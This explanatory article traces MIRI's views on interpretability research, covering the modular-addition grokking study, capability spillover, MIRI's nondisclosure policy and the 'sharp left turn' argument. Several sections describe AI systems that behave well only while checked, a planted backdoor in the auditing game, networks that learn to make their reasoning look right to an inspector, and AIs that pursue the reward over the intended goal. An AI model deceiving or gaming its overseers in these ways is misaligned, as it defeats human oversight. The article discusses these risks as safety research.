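# MIRI on interpretability research: its support, its warning about capabilities, and its turn to policy

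## What interpretability is, and why a safety institute might fear its success

Interpretability is research that explains an AI system's behaviour by what happens inside it. Most AI research instead concerns capabilities, meaning what a system can do and how to make it do more. People often study interpretability for safety, because seeing how a system arrives at its outputs gives them a better chance of noticing that it is moving toward behaviour its builders did not intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worried about advanced AI for more than two decades, has praised this research. Its president, Nate Soares, has also warned that the research may become dangerous if it succeeds. Both positions start from how engineers make AI systems and how little they know about them.

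### Why a trained network is opaque

An ordinary program does something because a person wrote a rule for it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI systems with a food delivery app that lets the customer add a tip. A programmer wrote the tipping function, and another programmer can find the lines that produce it.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, and large networks have billions of them. Developers choose the general shape of the network, the data and the training procedure. The procedure then compares the network's output with the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Neel Nanda,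 who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described the instruction that training gives the network as "Be a bit more like this data point next time" in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The instruction doesn't specify the steps between input and output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

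A network is opaque even to an engineer who can print every weight, because the printout doesn't show what the weights do. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious kind, tries to explain the weights by recovering the algorithms a network has learned. Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder and one of the first to attempt this systematically, thinks of it as compiling in reverse, from the network back to code that a person could read. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a summary that another researcher wrote after long exchanges with him, he accepts that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel.

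### An algorithm recovered from the weights

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an explanation of this kind for one very small network. The network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but with only one layer. Its task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So 100 plus 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

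The network soon memorized the training pairs, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The weights now contained some general method of adding, but the test scores didn't show what it was.

A schoolchild would add and then subtract. The network used trigonometry. It first places each number a on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The middle of the network then combines the positions of the two inputs through identities such as

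cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

which give the position of the sum. Adding numbers has become adding angles, and because a full turn leads back to the starting point, the subtraction of 113 takes care of itself. Finally the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One circle would not reliably distinguish the right answer, since some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. A candidate that is wrong by eight scores 0.998 at frequency 14, nearly the same as the correct answer, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong candidate totals about 1.4 and the right one totals 5.

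Researchers can read a neat explanation like this into numbers that don't support it, so the team tested it against the network, partly by taking measurements. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduced the part of the network that turns its inner activity into answers, with an error below 0.55%. Of the 512 neurons (the small units in the middle of the network), 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency.

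The more convincing tests changed the network and measured the effect. When the team replaced the activity of those 433 neurons with the values that the formula gave, the network's error rose by 3% and its accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance. Deleting everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, so the rest had been noise. When the team removed the ten patterns from the network's inner activity, the network did worse than if it had assigned equal probability to all 113 answers.

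Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers looked for it in earlier snapshots of the same network, measuring how well each performed with only the five frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400 the circle method developed while the score on unseen pairs stayed flat. The score jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers. An ability can therefore be present, or nearly so, before any test of behaviour reveals it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) has a starker example from a different simple architecture. Training on badly mislabelled data had left some networks with an accuracy of 0.40%. The researchers extracted the pattern in the weights and built an idealized network from it, which reached 95.8%.

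It is uncertain how far this carries over to larger systems. Nanda and colleagues stress that the analysis took much manual work, that their measures fit one task, and that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. Even for this toy problem, other researchers found that a change in the training settings could produce a different circuit, which averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) then argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both circuits are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Researchers were still working out how two-layer networks learn the task in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). Language models are much harder to analyze because their individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things,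 so a researcher does not even know in advance which parts to examine.

### What safety researchers want from it

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its builders intend, even when it is much more capable than they are. This is hard to confirm because training rewards outputs, and a system that behaves well only while someone is checking can give the same outputs for a long time as one that shares its builders' aims. Amodei compares testing for deceit from the outside to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may tell you something, but nobody should rely on it. Amodei would like a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably catch a tendency to lie or to seek power, along with more ordinary faults.

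Olah's team at OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic, practised for this with what it called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance to make it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher must find the change by examining only the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. If auditors could win this game reliably, a developer could inspect a system before release, discard it if it had learned the wrong thing, and try again. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* adds the condition that the system must not be actively trying to fool the tools, but many safety researchers worry most about systems that would.

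Another hope is that interpretability will help developers predict how a model will act in a situation that no test covered, or when a model in training is about to acquire a new ability. The modular-addition work is a small proof that the second kind of prediction is at least conceivable. Olah also hopes for what he calls deliberate design. Researchers now improve AI systems mostly by trying many changes and keeping those that raise the scores. With good enough tools, they could work out why a system succeeds or fails and build the next one accordingly. He also expects attitudes to change. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not think to worry about a bigger pile, but someone who has seen a bridge properly analysed will notice when the analysis is missing.

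Researchers could even train a network by grading its reasoning as well as its answers. But Olah and his co-authors warn that a network rewarded for reasoning that looks right to an inspector may learn only to make it look right.

### Why the same knowledge builds stronger systems

Deliberate design is a safety proposal, but it would also be an excellent way to build more powerful AI. Sharkey and colleagues list better training among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, next to monitoring for dangerous behaviour. The overlap is hard to avoid because a tool that locates the part of a network responsible for a lie can probably also locate the part responsible for a mistake in arithmetic, and even a company that cares only about sales would want to fix the arithmetic. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* makes the general point that models nobody understands are harder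 to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on; understanding them removes all three problems.

A capability spillover is a gain in capabilities that results from safety research. The modular-addition study offers a possible example. Its networks never generalized without weight decay or a similar constraint, which is useful advice for anyone training a network. But the advice was not new, and no company needs a network that is better at modular addition, so the spillover was probably close to zero. A comparable finding about how a leading model learns to plan or write software could have a much larger effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists faster capabilities progress as a possible harm, but judges that interpretability had historically contributed little to it, with some recent exceptions.

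Olah grants that his research probably speeds up capabilities, and he is willing to accept that. He reasons that the effect depends on whether design based on understanding can beat automated search for better designs. If it can, capabilities will advance faster, but the field will also move towards building systems it understands, which he expects to help alignment a good deal. If it cannot, both the acceleration and that benefit disappear, but auditing remains useful. This is a good argument that deliberate design would bring both the benefit and the harm or neither, but it does not settle which is larger, and Olah is betting on the benefit.

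The question is whether a piece of research speeds up alignment more than it speeds up capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerously capable systems are eight years away, a shortfall of two years. A discovery that saves one year of alignment work and brings dangerous systems six months closer cuts the shortfall to eighteen months. If it instead saves six months of alignment work and brings those systems a year closer, the shortfall grows to two and a half years, even though the discovery still helped alignment. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon named the underlying principle differential intellectual progress. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* quotes Muehlhauser's definition, which prioritizes progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. The principle is difficult to apply because nobody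 can measure either effect when a result is new, so a researcher deciding whether to publish has to guess at both.

### MIRI and its two judgements

Salamon now sits on the board of MIRI, which has thought about this trade-off for longer than most organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realized within about three years that aligning such an AI with humane values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy described as highly theoretical. Soares, a former Google and Microsoft engineer, was the main author of its 2015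 research agenda on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an idealized reasoner should think and choose. He was executive director until 2023, when he became president and Malo Bourgon became chief executive. MIRI's *Team* page still lists them in those roles in 2026. The institute now campaigns to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment.

In a short 2023 post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares calls interpretability some of the best research available for improving humanity's odds, at least among the kinds that many people can pursue in small steps. He also predicts that if the field succeeds well enough to matter, it will lead to serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe, and that its researchers will have to start working in private before that happens.

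## 2018 to 2020: MIRI keeps its own research private and seeks AI that is transparent by design

When Soares told interpretability researchers to expect to work in private, MIRI had already been doing so for about six years. In its private research, MIRI was looking for a different way of building AI that would produce systems people understood from the start, rather than working on interpretability. It kept this work private partly because it feared that success would help others build more capable systems.

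The secrecy began in April 2017, when MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that it would keep some exploratory research private until at least the end of that year. Its senior staff had come to think general AI, AI with roughly the range of human abilities, might arrive sooner than they had assumed. They were also unsure how far the new research would overlap with capabilities research. Privacy would lower the risk of speeding up general AI and leaving less time for alignment, and it would spare researchers from having to weigh the dangers of every new result.

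### Building transparency in

In November 2018, Soares and other MIRI staff described the new research in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI had decided against trying to make existing kinds of AI more robust. Soares felt that even after great progress in robustness, a general AI built on similar principles would still be "too opaque to align in practice".

He supported this with a comparison to evolution, which produced human intelligence without any model of what it was doing. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but the resulting minds care about other things, so people use birth control and play video games. Soares feared the same outcome from gradient descent, which produces today's networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their weights. Engineers could use this method to build general AI without understanding what they had built, then find that it was pursuing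 something other than what they had trained it to do.

MIRI therefore looked for new foundations for optimization, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Optimization here means searching for a system that performs a task well. The replacement for gradient descent had to apply to as wide a range of problems, though it could be slower and harder to use. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made easy to follow without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI, and to run experiments on alignment problems that nobody had yet put into software. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that lets a computer check much of a program's logic before running it. Soares gave no technical details, and he admitted that the new methods would not soon be able to do tasks such as sorting cat pictures.

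An interpretability researcher starts with a network that already works and has to find out how. The researchers who studied modular addition, for instance, had to discover that their network was using trigonometry. Someone building for transparency instead decides beforehand what each part is for and rejects any change that would make the parts impossible to explain. According to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), developers should know which problem each part of the system is solving and how the parts interact, and they should be able to account for all the computation that gives the system its general intelligence. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can explain fairly simply why it has no unforeseen holes. It wanted developers to have this understanding during design because it did not expect them to be able to align most kinds of general AI afterwards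 without delays of several years.

A transparent design may never become a capable system. Any programmer can write a transparent program that adds numbers, but nobody has written one that recognizes cats as well as a trained network does, which is a large part of why the field relies on training. Charlie Steiner made a similar point in a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a forum post that linked to the update. He argued that anything that can classify pictures of cats will be very complicated, and he doubted that a different kind of model would change that. At best, a designer might arrange the complexity in layers of reusable pieces, each small enough for a person to think about. Interpretability research at least starts with a working system, although researchers may not finish explaining it in time.

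### The reasons for secrecy

The 2018 update also turned the temporary measure into a general policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most new results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Soares said he was explaining his own thinking, not arguing that any rational person in his position would do the same.

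One of Soares's reasons for keeping the research private was that it might also advance AI capabilities. The research aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares could not tell what else such understanding would make possible, and he used two comparisons to explain why.

The first was interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a number is between 4 and 9, for example, its square root is between 2 and 3. This keeps track of errors but doesn't make calculations faster. If a theory of alignment turned out to be like that, Soares thought, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. The second comparison was probability theory. It cannot classify a picture by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about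 it much, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. A theory of alignment that resembled probability theory might lead to more capable AI in a way that nobody could foresee for five or ten years. Soares did not know which comparison would fit, so he favoured holding results back, possibly for a very long time.

He acknowledged that this worry would matter less if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already close to general AI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence capabilities. He considered this plausible but did not want a policy that was safe only if it was true. Leading AI systems have continued to come from gradient descent since then, so research into an alternative would probably have advanced capabilities less than he feared, though it is hard to be confident without seeing the results.

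Another reason for secrecy was to help researchers focus, which was hard partly because they feared spillover. Soares reported that he and his colleagues tended to shy away from ideas if they hadn't yet considered whether those ideas could be dangerous, and that the ideas they avoided might include most of the important ones. People said they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions at retreats where everyone knew that whatever they said would stay private. This evidence is weak because it comes from MIRI researchers' accounts of their own experience. But if they were right, secrecy would help even if every fear about a result proved unfounded, because researchers could explore an idea before worrying about its dangers.

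Checking whether a result was safe to release could take MIRI a lot of effort, as it did with logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Soares quotes Salamon's recollection that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result was not dangerous before releasing it, even though it involved no practical engineering. Soares observed that machine learning researchers were not using it. Under the new policy, a researcher with a result like this could tell colleagues immediately, and MIRI would need to examine the risks only if it wanted to publish.

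Soares thought privacy would also free researchers from wondering how their work looked to other people. He pointed out that scientists have often done early work in isolation and that many company founders value working in secret. He did not consider this benefit a major argument by itself.

MIRI had other reasons for keeping its research private. It was in a hurry, and explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders was slow. Soares compared the research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena but recorded them in hundreds of pages of notes. Most scientists could safely wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn the notes into a few equations. MIRI also believed that enough other people were already working on outreach. By waiting, it could decide later which results to develop and whether to share them with everyone or only with other closed safety groups.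 Soares later wanted a similar kind of closed sharing for interpretability research. A year earlier, MIRI had been less concerned about the time spent writing. In its April 2017 announcement, it conceded that writing up results was often worth the time.

### What the policy cost

Soares expected the costs to be substantial and named five:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
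- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would receive less useful criticism from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would have less work to look at when deciding whether to support it.
- Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and cause social difficulties.

He planned to offset part of the first drawback through recruitment and was not very worried about the second. He expected MIRI to bear the rest more or less in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting such a policy years earlier, when it had less money and outreach was a larger part of its work.

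Readers outside MIRI raised concerns about the policy in the comments on Bensinger's post. Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, found the argument about focus convincing but called secrecy a very bad strategy for building a field. Donald Hobson was concerned about future researchers, who would prepare for a job at MIRI by reading its published work, and suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it was confident they were safe. A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout understood the decision but did not look forward to spending a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

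MIRI's supporters also lost a way to check its progress. MIRI used to publish forecasts of its progress in each research area, on a scale from one to five, and grade itself a year later. In its review of 2018, MIRI graded only its public work, which was a smaller share of the total than Scott Garrabrant, the researcher who made the forecasts, had expected. MIRI warned readers not to treat the grades as a measure of its overall progress. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

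The predicted difficulty with donors appeared the following year. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that the fundraiser brought in $601,120 against a target of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or could not evaluate research they could not see. MIRI listed this as one plausible cause, along with others such as lower cryptocurrency prices, changes to American tax law and happening not to receive any very large gifts. It did not know how much each had contributed. The drop did not leave MIRI short of money, as Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million in 2020.

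### The research push fails

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. A year later, in *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019), he still reported steady progress. He wrote that he felt a little less confused every week, and gave the example of finding that three apparently unrelated problems all required the same branch of mathematics. But he was disappointed that clearing up confusion had taken so much time, and he had expected more exciting results by then. MIRI was about to have 20 people on its research team and still planned to hire more.

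In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They stopped partly because Soares thought general AI might be close enough, and alignment difficult enough, that research moving this slowly would not be ready in time.

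MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, up from about $6 million in 2019 and $3.75 million in 2018. These totals include its other research and, in 2020, the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, so they do not show what this project cost.

Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory. Because the technical work was private, outside researchers could not tell which of his three explanations was right, or avoid the same mistakes if they tried something similar. The 2018 list only partly covers this drawback of secrecy, under the loss of outside criticism.

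After giving up on its own approach, MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was looking for new ones. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most proposals in the field and did not expect their next project to resemble what was popular elsewhere. The search led to MIRI's 2024 decision to put policy first.

### Olah's case for reading trained networks

Olah was more hopeful about understanding networks that people had already trained. The fullest early statement of his position is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger published on 1 November 2019. Hubinger had interned at MIRI and then at OpenAI, and his résumé dates the start of his MIRI fellowship to that month. He was presenting Olah's views, not MIRI's, and Olah commented that the summary was pretty accurate. MIRI agreed to let Hubinger keep his research public by default, an exception to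 its policy of keeping research private.

Hubinger lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance. The first three are auditing, deliberate design, and grading a network's reasoning as well as its answers. The third might use model diffing, which Olah's team was developing to compare two networks by the concepts they use. Hubinger suggested that an overseer could apply it to successive versions of one network to see what training had changed.

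The fourth, which Olah considered less likely to work out, is to use AI as a microscope. Olah imagined training a network only to predict data, then examining what it had learned and leaving any action to people. Developers usually want a system that gives answers or takes actions itself. Google Translate must contain much knowledge about languages that its translations don't make explicit, and a microscope version would let a linguist examine that knowledge directly. Olah conceded that such systems would probably lose out commercially to AI that acts by itself, though a developer with a large lead might be able to rely on them for a while. In a later review of the post, the researcher Daniel Filan proposed Go as a test. Programs stronger than the best human players had been freely available for a couple of years, and people had learned a lot from watching them play, but as far as he knew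 nobody had learned anything new about Go from examining their internals.

All four depend on people being able to understand powerful networks, which MIRI doubted. Olah had found that better image classifiers were often easier to interpret than weaker ones. He thought this was because a weak network lacks the capacity to represent the right concepts and uses muddled ones instead. He expected networks to become easier to interpret until they reached roughly human ability, and then harder as their concepts became alien to people. Filan thought image classifiers were weak evidence for this. He thought a network might use familiar concepts that were still hard to find, and he did not expect the team's method of inspecting neurons and weights by hand to work for much larger systems.

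In the comments on the post, the forum user Raemon questioned Olah's bet that this research would help alignment more than it sped up capabilities. Raemon suspected that the argument for it was a little too clever, because perhaps opaque methods could never produce general AI, and partial understanding might be enough to build it but not to align it. Hubinger replied that evolution had reached general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably get there too. He argued that better understanding would add routes that were easier to align, and that if one of them also became the fastest, even developers in a hurry would take it. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought that understanding machines would simply help people build ones that did what they wanted. If Raemon was right, he added, perhaps researchers should work in secret until they knew how to build something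 both capable and safe. Shah meant this to show how odd Raemon's argument was, but Soares later recommended something close to it.

In comments under the post, Olah said he did not think interpretability was speeding up capabilities yet, and that he would be more cautious if it were. In his experience, trial and error was very hard to beat. His team had studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found a group of neurons, all in one place, that detected curved surfaces in three dimensions. This suggested adding neurons there to improve how the network handled shape. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Olah therefore expected interpretability to produce useful safety work well before it made much difference to capabilities, the reverse of the order that Soares would predict in 2023.

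Olah expected the gap to close under some conditions. Researchers learn little more from most experiments than whether the score went up or down, and he thought they could learn vastly more by understanding the resulting network. He had also asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted to use it to find ways to improve their models. Olah concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do that, and that it would then also start to help capabilities.

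## 2021 to early 2023: why MIRI's leaders praised interpretability and thought it insufficient

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had given up on their own approach to making AI transparent and had nothing to replace it. Over the next two years, they often commented on other people's work and thought most of it would not help. Interpretability was one of the few kinds of work they praised, but they expected it to fall well short of what alignment would need.

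### Praise in a bleak assessment

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions online from invited guests, most of them anonymous. MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript on 11 November. When a guest asked how he felt about the safety community and its recent growth, he answered, "Very grim." He thought almost everybody was avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects certain to produce a publishable paper.

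Yudkowsky counted Olah among a handful of exceptions because Olah was trying to do work "on a pathway to anything important at all". But he expected Olah to get "far too little done far too late". He predicted that when a dangerous system arrived, researchers would be able to point to an interesting pattern in layer 47 of the network but would still need to know whether the system was plotting to kill them. His praise was for working on the right problem and implied little about the chance of success. He also praised Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, for trying to have foundational ideas, but said the ideas were all wrong.

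One guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that if there were decades to work on them, he would value small problems as much as the guest did, but that he expected less time and a harder problem. He imagined developers with a system that would kill everyone if they made it more powerful. They had no idea how to read what went on inside it, and their papers about small problems had never led to anything larger. The lack of interpretability is part of the disaster he imagined, which helps explain why he respected people who worked on it.

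In its October 2021 newsletter, MIRI also wrote that it was "quite excited" about the work of Redwood Research, a new alignment organization, and suggested that supporters apply for jobs there. In 2022 it was still directing engineers to Redwood, which needed them more than MIRI did. Yudkowsky had been more guarded in the September session. When a guest suggested that Redwood could run the large, unpublished machine learning projects Yudkowsky wanted to try, he said he had not ruled it out, but that Redwood had yet to show it could build advanced AI. By early 2023 he was telling podcast hosts that Redwood was the only group of its kind he really trusted, though it was tiny.

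MIRI was endorsing Redwood's judgement and effort more than interpretability. Redwood's first project was to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting injured. Its researchers became known for interpretability later, when they traced how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, MIRI offered prize money for a different approach to understanding AI. The Visible Thoughts Project aimed to produce a language model that would write down its thinking as it worked, so that people could read some of it without analyzing the weights. In the announcement, Soares hypothesized that training a model to do this would make it easier to understand. He added that it might also make the model more capable, though that was not the goal.

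The project used text adventure games, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI wanted people to write long games that included the dungeon master's thoughts before each reply, such as what the player was probably paying attention to and where the tension in the story lay. Developers could then train a model on the annotated games. The thoughts had to help produce the reply, because an explanation made up afterwards would reveal little about how the model had chosen its words. Researchers could check this by editing a thought. If the model had written that a door was locked and a researcher changed "locked" to "open", the next passage should let the player through.

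MIRI offered $20,000 each for the first ten games of about 1,000 steps, and $1 million for a larger collection of 100. It was also looking for staff. In 2022, MIRI told people that the project was the best way for them to show they could run a large piece of alignment work without much supervision.

Other developers soon found different ways to get models to write out their reasoning. In early 2022, researchers at Google found that large language models solved more multi-step problems if the prompt included a few examples with the reasoning spelled out. From 2024, companies trained models to reason at length in text before answering. These methods didn't require a library of annotated adventure games, and they greatly improved capabilities, the side effect that Soares had mentioned in passing.

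It is less clear how much the written reasoning reveals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of obstacles to alignment that MIRI hosts on its website, Yudkowsky wrote that words expose only a surface layer even of human thought, and that the layers underneath are not in any dataset. A model could learn to write plausible thoughts while doing much of its reasoning in some other way. Finding out would again require looking inside the network.

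### Soares's endorsement and Yudkowsky's prizes

MIRI's clearest endorsement of interpretability came in July 2022, in Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. It covers more than a dozen approaches to alignment, most of them through short dialogues between Soares and imagined versions of the people behind them. The imagined Neel Nanda asks what would happen if researchers got a lot of interpretability. Soares answers that this would be great and that he "full-throatedly" endorses humanity putting more effort into it. He had not checked most of the dialogues with those people and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them, so the exchange is good evidence of his own view but not of Nanda's.

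Soares made this endorsement in an otherwise critical post. He thought that most people entering the field chose research that would not solve the central problem even if it achieved everything they hoped for, and that at worst they did capabilities research and called it alignment. He named interpretability as an exception. The post also includes a reply by his colleague Rob Bensinger to another researcher's plan. Bensinger's reply identifies interpretability as the field's big bottleneck, and Soares wrote that he liked it.

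Yudkowsky had a larger sum in mind in early 2023. *General Artificial Intelligence Threats*, a Substack post about his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, reports that he wondered whether billionaires would put up about $10 billion in prizes to attract young physicists to the field. That is more than a thousand times what MIRI spent in 2020. The post is a brief secondhand account and gives only a rough figure.

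The proposal is a little surprising, because Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that giving the safety field more money would mostly produce more low-quality work. Interpretability may be better suited to prizes than most alignment research, since a judge can test some of its claims. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, replaced parts of their network with the formula they had found and measured whether the network still added correctly. Claims that a method would keep a far more capable system aligned are much harder to check, because nobody can safely try the method.

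### The sharp left turn

Soares judged every approach in his post by whether it addressed the "sharp left turn", a problem he had described in his previous post. He predicted that at some stage an AI's capabilities will quickly generalize to domains far from its training, but its alignment will not. Many of the properties that had made the system safe would then fail.

He and Yudkowsky both rely on the comparison with human evolution that MIRI had used in 2018, but here the timing matters most. For a very long time, people's behaviour roughly served the spread of their genes, and *AGI Ruin* points out that the invention of farming did not immediately change this. That changed later, during a burst of technology that included contraception and was extremely fast compared with natural selection. The abilities people had evolved for a much simpler life were good enough to get them to the Moon,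 but their concern for spreading their genes did not grow to match.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect the same from gradient descent. One is that a false belief about the world leads to bad predictions, so training can correct it, but a system with the wrong goal may score perfectly for as long as that goal leads to the right behaviour. A robot rewarded for bringing coffee might come to want people to have coffee, or to want the reward itself. Nobody could tell which from its behaviour until it found a way to get the reward without bringing any coffee.

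The other reason is that general problem-solving seems to have a fairly simple core. A training process that finds this core improves a system at many tasks at once, including tasks that nobody trained it on. Yudkowsky thinks alignment has no such core. He compares making an AI accept correction to training a system on a lot of arithmetic and then teaching it that, as a special case, 222 plus 222 equals 555. The system may give that answer throughout its training. But if it has learned to add, its general method gives 444, and the special case is likely to break when the system faces new problems.

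Soares adds that many of the gains may not come from gradient descent. Much of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks, not genes. If an AI similarly builds on its own discoveries, its capabilities could grow without developers having a chance to adjust its goals along the way.

Soares also summarized objections in his own words. In his summary, the researcher Vivek Hebbar pointed out that every step of training gives the system information about what its developers want as well as how to achieve it. With a good enough measure of success, they could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares answered that this assumes all the gains come from training. He also imagined Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, telling him he was overconfident. They argued in his imagined exchange that evolution never tried to make people care about their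 genes, so developers who look for bad goals and train against them might succeed with only a little cleverness. Soares replied that hoping for the best while training does not begin to address the problem, and he asked for specific ideas.

Shah and Ngo's imagined objection has some force, because evolution is a single case. Yudkowsky acknowledges this but argues that people should take it seriously because it is the only case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. The prediction is also very hard to test. Soares wrote that his model does not predict much more advance evidence than people already have. If today's language models behave well in unfamiliar situations, he can answer, without contradicting himself, that the turn has not happened yet. He may be right, but such evidence is unlikely to change many minds on either side.

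### What interpretability would have to achieve

Soares thought interpretability could solve this problem by itself only if it succeeded "so wildly" that it met three conditions:

- The tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts after the sharp left turn.
- The system would need an architecture that made it unusually easy to aim at a goal of the developers' choosing.
- The tools would have to give developers such a deep understanding of the system that they could use it to do the aiming.

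Elsewhere in the post, Soares explains why he expects tools to stop working. He imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The observer finds the hunger instincts, decodes the visual cortex and gets a decent idea of what each animal is seeing. This works up through the primates. Then one species develops language and abstract thought, and the scans don't help the observer work out what a mathematician is thinking about topology. Soares uses the story to criticize a plan to train one AI to report what another knows, but it applies equally to tools that people operate. Olah, who was far more hopeful, also expected networks to become harder to interpret once their concepts went beyond human ones.

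A commenter on the post noted that scientists who want to understand the human brain spend much of their time on animal brains, and suggested that work on weaker AI systems might carry over to stronger ones. Another suspected that scientists study animals mostly for ethical reasons. A third, reconstructing Soares's position, doubted that he would call a complete understanding of current models useless. This commenter took his concern to be that researchers were nowhere near a complete understanding, and would have little time to study a system with something like human intelligence before others built their own. One reader proposed that a test of relevant progress in interpretability would be finding out what crows and ravens are saying to each other.

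The condition about architecture matters because someone who finds a bad goal in a system may be unable to remove it. In the modular-addition network, researchers could delete one frequency and measure the damage. The goals of a very capable system might be spread across the whole network, or depend on so much else that any change would break the system. To show how little anyone knows about aiming AI, Soares uses the example of building one that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal would be terrible but relatively simple, because diamond is just carbon atoms in a regular arrangement and the AI would not need to accept correction. Even so, he thinks nobody has any idea how to make a system keep this goal through a sharp left turn. Interpretability researchers mostly have to work with the architectures that companies choose, whereas MIRI's abandoned research project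 had tried to create a suitable one from the start.

Even if a system were readable and had a convenient architecture, developers would still have to aim it at the goals they intended. They would need to understand an alien mind well enough to reshape or rebuild it, in whatever time remained after the first general AI appeared. In 2022, Soares did not see people seriously trying to reach this level of understanding. He thought they had chosen more achievable targets, and that their progress was consistent with never reaching the ambitious ones.

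Soares was sceptical about all three conditions. In a footnote he compared interpretability with John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts. Soares thought it slightly more plausible that interpretability would let people understand and aim one of the first general AIs than that Wentworth's idea would hold strongly enough to let them do so. He called both very unlikely but thought both deserved a serious effort.

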